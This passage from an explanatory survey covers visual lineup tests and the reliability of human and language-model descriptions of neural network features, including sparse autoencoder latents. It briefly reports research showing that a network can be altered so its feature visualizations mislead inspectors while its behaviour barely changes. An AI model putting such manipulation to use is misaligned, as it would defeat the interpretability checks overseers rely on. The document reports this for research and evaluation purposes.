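If K viewers judge independently, the number who pick the real plot by chance follows a binomial distribution. The probability that at least k of them do so is

P(X ≥ k) = Σ C(K, i) × 0.05ⁱ × 0.95ᴷ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to K,

where C(K, i) is the number of ways to choose i viewers out of K.

| Viewers who pick the real plot | Probability by chance with 5 viewers | Probability by chance with 10 viewers |
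|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 0.226 | 0.401 |
| At least 2 | 0.023 | 0.086 |
| At least 3 | 0.001 | 0.012 |

By this formula, the probability that all five pick the real plot by chance is about 0.0000003. That is far too low if they see the same 20 plots. Even without a pattern, one plot will look oddest, and there is a 1/20 probability that it is the real one. If all viewers notice the same things, they will then all pick it, so five viewers provide no more evidence than one. Giving each viewer a fresh set of 19 shuffled plots helps, because the real plot then has to look odder than all 95 of them. The probability of that happening by chance is 1/96, or about 0.01.

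Actual viewers fall between independence and complete agreement. In a lineup from *Model Choice and Diagnostics for Linear Mixed-Effects Models* (2015), 11 of 73 viewers picked the real plot. If the viewers had guessed independently, the binomial formula gives a probability of about 0.001 for that many or more. The paper instead reports 0.0171, which accounts for all the viewers seeing the same lineup. This is still good evidence of a pattern, even though 85% of the viewers did not pick the real plot.

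### How lineups compare with conventional tests

In *Validation of Visual Statistical Inference, Applied to Linear Models* (2013), Majumder, Hofmann and Cook compared lineups with conventional tests on simulated data, where they knew whether a pattern was present. Overall, the lineups did about as well as the conventional tests. They did better when contaminated data violated the conventional test's assumptions, and they were also more likely to detect large effects. A few people seemed to outperform the conventional test even on the hardest tasks.

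These results show that judging by eye can be a respectable test, at least for simple plots, but not that it should replace calculation. *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests* (2023) reports that Majumder and colleagues themselves considered lineups generally unnecessary where a conventional test exists. Lineups are most useful where there isn't one, as with a set of photographs that seem to have something in common. But success with scatterplots is only indirect evidence that people would do well with photographs.

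Standard lineups also force the viewer to pick something, so researchers can't separate the viewer's ability to see differences from their readiness to report them. *Old Wine in a New Bottle?* (Long and Kay, 2024) reanalysed an experiment in which viewers saw four images at a time and could answer that there was no discernible difference. Half of the trials had no odd one out. One participant reported a difference in 75% of the trials that had one and in 31% of those that didn't. Two other participants were about equally good at telling the two kinds of trial apart for most colour schemes, but one was much more reluctant to report a difference.

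*To design interfaces for exploratory data analysis, we need theories* (2021) makes a more basic criticism of the comparison plots. Researchers have to choose how to generate them, and some choices represent a situation nobody believed in. In those cases, picking out the real plot shows only that an implausible assumption is false.

### A lineup for "sky" photographs

The choice of comparison sets would matter a lot in a lineup of photographs. The design below is a hypothetical example, and its results are invented.

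Suppose a researcher takes the 24 CIFAR-10 photographs whose loss rose most in one training step, and thinks they have sky in common. They include 12 birds, 8 ships and 4 deer. If the other 19 sets were random photographs, they would contain frogs, trucks and cats, and a viewer could pick out the real set by its large number of birds and ships alone.

A better method is to shuffle the recorded changes in loss among photographs of the same class and take the 24 photographs with the largest rises. Each class keeps the same list of changes, so every comparison set also has 12 birds, 8 ships and 4 deer. The researcher repeats this to make 19 comparison sets, mixes in the real set, removes the class names and the network's predictions, and shows all 20 to someone who has never seen the real one. If the real set has mostly blue backgrounds and the others have birds in trees and ships in harbours,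 the viewer should find it easily.

Stricter comparison sets would exclude further explanations.

| What the comparison sets share with the real one | What a correct pick would suggest |
|---|---|
| Only the number of photographs | The real set has something visible in common, perhaps just its classes |
| The mix of classes | The change in loss is related to something visible besides class |
| The mix of classes and the losses before the step | The viewer did not simply notice that the photographs were hard to classify |
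| The mix of classes and the amount of blue | The photographs share more than blueness |

Even the second row depends on the implausible assumption that, within a class, a photograph's appearance is unrelated to its change in loss. With enough viewers, the real set would probably stand out for some reason. The reasons viewers give, and whether they still succeed with the stricter sets, would therefore be more informative than a low probability alone.

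If the researcher has sorted the real set by eye, every comparison set in the lineup needs the same sorting. Twenty photographs chosen for their blue skies will stand out from any mixed set, whether or not the network responds to sky, and so would twenty chosen for red objects. Buja and colleagues likewise repeated their search for the best view of the leukaemia data after every shuffle. Someone who doesn't know which set is real could sort all 20 sets and pull out of each the largest group that seems to belong together.

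Many of the shuffled sets would probably yield a "sky" group too, because birds and ships often appear against the sky. The evidence would be the size of the group. If the real set contained 19 sky photographs and the shuffled sets between 6 and 12, sky would clearly be related to the change in loss. A count of 10 in the real set would be no evidence of a relation, even though the sorter had correctly grouped the sky photographs.

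Once viewers have suggested "sky", researchers can run a conventional test, but they need new data. Buja and colleagues warn against testing for a pattern in the same dataset where it was noticed. The researcher could train another network on photographs the viewers haven't seen, make 99 shuffled sets, and have someone count the sky photographs in all 100 sets without knowing which is real. The chance of the real set having the highest count by luck would be at most 1/100. The person counting would have to decide whether a photograph of birds against pale haze counts as sky, but wouldn't need the correct definition of sky. A strict counter and a lenient one would get different totals, but both could still find that the real set has the most.

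## How reliably people and AI judges identify features from examples

A lineup can show that photographs share something visible, but not that viewers understand what the network responds to. Prediction is a better test of that understanding, because someone who concludes from a unit's strongest examples that it responds to sky should be able to tell which new photographs will activate it.

### Predicting a unit's response

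Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues ran this test on Inception V1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). Participants saw nine images that strongly activated one of the network's channels and nine that activated it very little. They then chose which of two new photographs, one of each kind, they thought activated the channel strongly. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

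The examples were either natural exemplars, which are photographs from an existing collection, or synthetic visualizations, which a program makes by starting from noise and adjusting the pixels to make the activation as high as possible. In the first experiment, ten participants were right 92% of the time with natural exemplars, 82% with synthetic visualizations, and about half the time with no examples. If people guess whenever they don't know, they knew the answer in 84% of trials with natural exemplars and 64% with synthetic visualizations. In a second experiment, 23 participants were right 91% of the time with natural exemplars and 72% with synthetic visualizations. The advantage of natural exemplars surprised Borowski and colleagues, who had included them only as a simple baseline.

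People who knew about neural networks did no better than lay people. People scored only slightly higher on channels chosen for being easy to interpret than on randomly chosen ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. The number of examples mattered more. When shown a single strongly activating photograph, people scored only 73%.

People can choose correctly without describing the feature correctly. If a unit's examples all show planes against blue sky, people who think it detects blue will usually choose as well as people who think it detects sky. Borowski and colleagues admit that they were often surprised when participants chose correctly, and did not know how the participants had done it.

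In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the test with nine image classifiers, 767 units and more than 1,900 crowd workers. Thirty people judged each unit. Scores with natural exemplars were about 80% for all nine networks, and again lower with synthetic visualizations. The networks had between 6.8 million and 89 million weights, and some were trained on 400 million images instead of about a million. None had units easier to interpret than those of Inception V1, which was almost ten years old.

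### Weaker activations

These scores come from the easiest version of the task, in which both new photographs are extreme cases. Zimmermann and colleagues also tested two of the networks with the same examples but less extreme new photographs, from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of each unit's activations. Scores dropped sharply even at the 99th percentile, where people shown synthetic visualizations did little better than chance.

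In a collection of a million photographs, 10,000 activate the unit more strongly than a photograph at the 99th percentile of activation. Nine examples from the top are a tiny and unusual sample of what the unit responds to.

The harder test would be unfair if a unit did one thing when strongly active and another when weakly active. Zimmermann and colleagues found that activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate group at the top. That makes two distinct roles less likely, though two kinds of image could still produce overlapping activations. Some of the drop in scores may also come from the task, since it is harder to say which of two photographs has more sky than which has any. But how well people understood a unit in the easy version, which used extreme cases, did not reliably predict how well they understood it in the harder versions.

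### Patterns that depend on the dataset

Examples can also mislead when they all come from one collection. For *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT, a 2018 language model, and looked at the sentences that most strongly activated units in its last layer. For unit 221, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from one set of Wikipedia passages reported events on particular dates, and those from novels described people taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Each of these three groups of sentences suggested a clear meaning for the unit, but the other two contradicted it.

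To find out how often people see such patterns, the researchers had two annotators look at each set of ten sentences without knowing how it was chosen.

| How the researchers chose the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators saw a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest activation of a unit | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Highest activation along a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| At random | 29 | 14% | 38% |

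The annotators found patterns less often in random sentences, which shows they weren't simply imagining patterns. But they found patterns as often for random directions as for units, so a clear pattern among the top examples is no evidence that a direction is special. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to BERT giving similar sentences similar activation vectors, so that the sentences farthest along almost any direction tend to be close together and share a topic. The four collections occupy different regions of activation space, and each has a different group of similar sentences farthest along a given direction. On average, the annotators found 2.5 different patterns per unit across the collections.

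Some of the patterns probably came from the annotators, since one reported 40 patterns in 25 sets and another reported 23 in 40 sets.

BERT's units may still have some consistent meaning. For 1.9% of word-unit pairs, the word became steadily more common or steadily less common as the unit's activation rose in all four collections. Chance alone would produce a steady trend about 1.7% of the time in one collection, and almost never in all four. Word counts revealed these trends, but a list of top sentences probably would not have.

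To address this problem, *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studies units that promote a particular next word and checks that their top examples come from at least two parts of a mixed collection. This precaution is sensible, but two parts is a weak requirement, and the paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur.

### What synthetic visualizations leave open

Synthetic visualizations don't depend on a collection of photographs, but they can also mislead. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualizations are unrelated to what its units normally respond to, while its behaviour on real photographs barely changes. An outside inspector therefore can't rely on visualizations of a network that someone else trained.

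Geirhos and colleagues also tested an ordinary Inception V1, and this result matters more because few networks are likely to have been manipulated like this. They compared the activations produced by a visualization of a class, such as "cat", with those produced by real photographs. Through roughly the first two thirds of the network, the visualization was no more similar to photographs of its own class than photographs of different classes are to each other. The similarity increased only in later layers. People can still learn something from such images, as the 82% score shows, but the network seems to process them differently from photographs.

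Geirhos and colleagues also prove that knowing which inputs give a unit its highest and lowest activations is not enough to predict its response to other inputs, unless one already knows a lot about the unit. They recommend using visualizations to suggest hypotheses but not to confirm them, and always checking real examples too. They add that people can also manipulate real examples.

### The coffee latent and the coffins

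Even real examples can lead to a wrong description. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) examined public sparse autoencoders for the language model Llama 3.1 8B. Another language model had written a description of each latent. One latent described as "references to coffee" was active on both "coffee" and "coffin" because it responded to the word fragment "coff".

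The latent's effect on the output also fitted the fragment. Given the beginning of a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, the model normally continued with "coffin", but when the researchers suppressed the latent, it wrote "casket". Similarly, a latent described as about Morocco was also active on "morsel" and "morals", and strengthening it made the model write about mornings.

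Ronge and colleagues explain the missed coffins by pointing to the word fragment and the automatic description, rather than to weak activations, where Anthropic researchers had warned that unrelated meanings might be found. Coffins are much rarer than coffee in ordinary text, so a small sample could easily miss them whatever the strength of the activation. A few sentences about coffins, written to test the description, would have exposed the mistake.

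A latent described as "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" was inactive on the word "coffee" by itself but active on "cup of poison". Another, supposedly about climate change, was active on more than 96% of all words and word fragments. Ronge and colleagues chose their cases by hand, so these don't show how common such failures are. They also found a coffee latent that behaved largely as described in English, German and Japanese.

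### Descriptions written and scored by a language model

Researchers use automatic descriptions because people are slow and expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing the roughly 7,000 units of Inception V1 would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000, and an autoencoder may have a million latents. *DLM-Scope* (2026) uses a typical automatic procedure:

1. Collect excerpts in which the latent is strongly active, excerpts in which it is less active, and random excerpts in which it is inactive.
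2. Show a language model some of the strongest examples, with the active words marked, and ask for a short description.
3. Give the model the description and a set of unmarked excerpts, and ask which of them activate the latent.
4. Compare the answers with the latent's real activations. The share of correct answers is the score.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) explains other ways to score a description. In "fuzzing", the judge sees excerpts with some words marked and decides whether the latent is active on those words. In "simulation", the judge predicts how strong the activations are, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. Simulation takes more compute.

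The result depends heavily on the test excerpts. Suppose a latent activates on every word that starts with "coff" and on nothing else. An easy test has five excerpts that mention coffee by name and five on unrelated subjects. A harder test has three that mention coffee, two about coffins, two that mention only espresso, and three on unrelated subjects.

| Description | Score on the easy test | Score on the harder test |
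|---|---|---|
| "Coffee and coffee drinks" | 10 out of 10 | 6 out of 10 |
| "Words that start with 'coff'" | 10 out of 10 | 10 out of 10 |
| "Any English text" | 5 out of 10 | 5 out of 10 |

The first description is wrong about both coffin excerpts and both espresso excerpts, but the easy test contains none of them. Ordinary scoring resembles the easy test because it uses random excerpts, which rarely include such near misses.

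AI judges seem fairly good. In *C²R* (2026), a language model described each latent from 15 excerpts, and GPT-5-mini predicted its activity on 15 new ones. GPT-5-mini's judgements matched people's 97.3% of the time, with a correlation of 0.74. The correlation is probably more informative, because two judges can agree very often just by both giving the most common answer. Replacing GPT-5-mini with GPT-5 gave similar scores, with correlations between 0.81 and 0.94.

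Comparing scores between studies is riskier. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variation in scores to choices in the scoring procedure and notes that larger models write descriptions that score higher. Zhang and Wang add that the scores hardly distinguish one autoencoder design from another.

### High scores without any learning

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so it has no features in the ordinary sense. Heap and colleagues used such networks to test the scores. They took the Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and replaced the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and spread. They trained autoencoders on both the original and randomized models, then had a language model describe and score 100 latents from each autoencoder.

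The scores for the trained and randomized versions were often very similar, and for the largest model they overlapped. The gap was wider for small models, and Anthropic researchers had earlier found a clear difference in single-layer models. So the scores can sometimes distinguish trained models from randomized ones, but not reliably.

The randomized models did well because their latents were often simple and easy to describe. Even an untrained model starts from the same vector each time it reads a given word, so an autoencoder can find a latent for that word. In an untrained Pythia model, one latent was active on "papers" and another on "trainers". When Heap and colleagues instead gave each word a new random vector every time it occurred, the scores fell to about chance.

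Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each latent's activation was spread across different words. The spread increased in later layers of trained models but stayed low in randomized ones. Only the trained models had latents that responded to many different words and still fitted their descriptions. This is good evidence that trained models contain something more abstract, which an average score does not show.

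The scores can therefore be accurate without showing that the model has learned what the descriptions name. "The word 'papers'" may perfectly describe a latent in a model that has learned nothing about papers. Korznikov and colleagues found a similar weakness when they left the model unchanged and restricted the autoencoder's training instead.

### Cases that a latent misses

A high score is also weak evidence that a latent responds to all the inputs it should. Suppose one excerpt in a thousand mentions coffee, and a latent fails to activate on half of these excerpts. A test with five random excerpts will include one of these failures only about once in 400 tries.

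In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave a language model 15 excerpts that activated a latent and asked it to write ten similar ones. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. The procedure uses no description of the latent, so a bad description can't affect the result.

Tian and colleagues measured the sensitivity of 2,061 latents from an autoencoder with about a million. Of the 1,347 latents with a description score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had one of 0.2 or less. The researchers conclude that many interpretable latents have poor sensitivity, but 6% is a small share to describe as "many". The share among all latents could well be higher, because they had first excluded almost four fifths of their sample for being too rare or for often failing to respond to shortened versions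 of their own examples.

The new texts might have failed because they weren't similar enough to the latent's real examples. To check, people compared texts with those examples without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the examples, close to the 83% for texts that had activated the latent, so the failures were mostly due to the latents.

Average sensitivity fell with size in all seven kinds of autoencoder that Tian and colleagues tested. One known cause is that narrower latents can activate in place of a broader latent in some cases, as they did with words that start with "a". *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) examines another kind of gap, in which a latent is active on a noun but not on the same noun with an adjective. These latents tended to have only slightly lower description scores than others, so the usual test would barely reveal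 the problem.

### Practices that the evidence supports

The simplest improvement is to take examples from the whole range of activations. According to Zhang and Wang, Anthropic's researchers did this in 2023 by adding random samples from each part of the range to the top examples. Some later work still uses only top examples. In *ScopeSAE* (2026), GPT-4o scores latents this way, and the latents come from a pool that has already passed two filters. The researchers checked GPT-4o's judgements against people's, but agreement about the top examples can't show what the latents do on other examples.

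Researchers should also choose some latents at random and publish their examples unsorted. Heap and colleagues did this for both trained and randomized models, so readers can see that many latents in the randomized models respond to a single word. Using examples from several datasets protects against the problem with BERT, but similar datasets would add little.

Raters should not know which examples are real, for the same reason that people viewing a lineup of plots should not know which one shows the real data. Bolukbasi and colleagues and Tian and colleagues both included sets of examples that should not have shown a pattern, which let them measure how often people saw one anyway.

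A random baseline can reveal a bad measure as well as a bad latent. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) applied several measures to trained autoencoders, an untrained one and random activations, using labelled photographs of birds and everyday scenes. Scores on two measures were clearly lower without training, as they should be. Scores on two others hardly changed, and one measure gave the untrained autoencoder a higher score than the trained ones.

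Researchers should state their predictions before they see the activations. Barez and colleagues report growing calls for interpretability claims to be reproducible and falsifiable. This advice rests more on general scientific reasoning than on experiments comparing studies with and without such predictions, but the coffee latent shows that a well-chosen prediction can reveal a lot.

A researcher who thinks a latent represents "sky" could check whether it represents "blue" instead. Before testing, the researcher would write down how the latent should respond under each description to a grey overcast sky and to a dog in front of a blue wall. If the latent then responds to the wall and not to the grey sky, the "sky" description was wrong, even if the original examples looked convincing.
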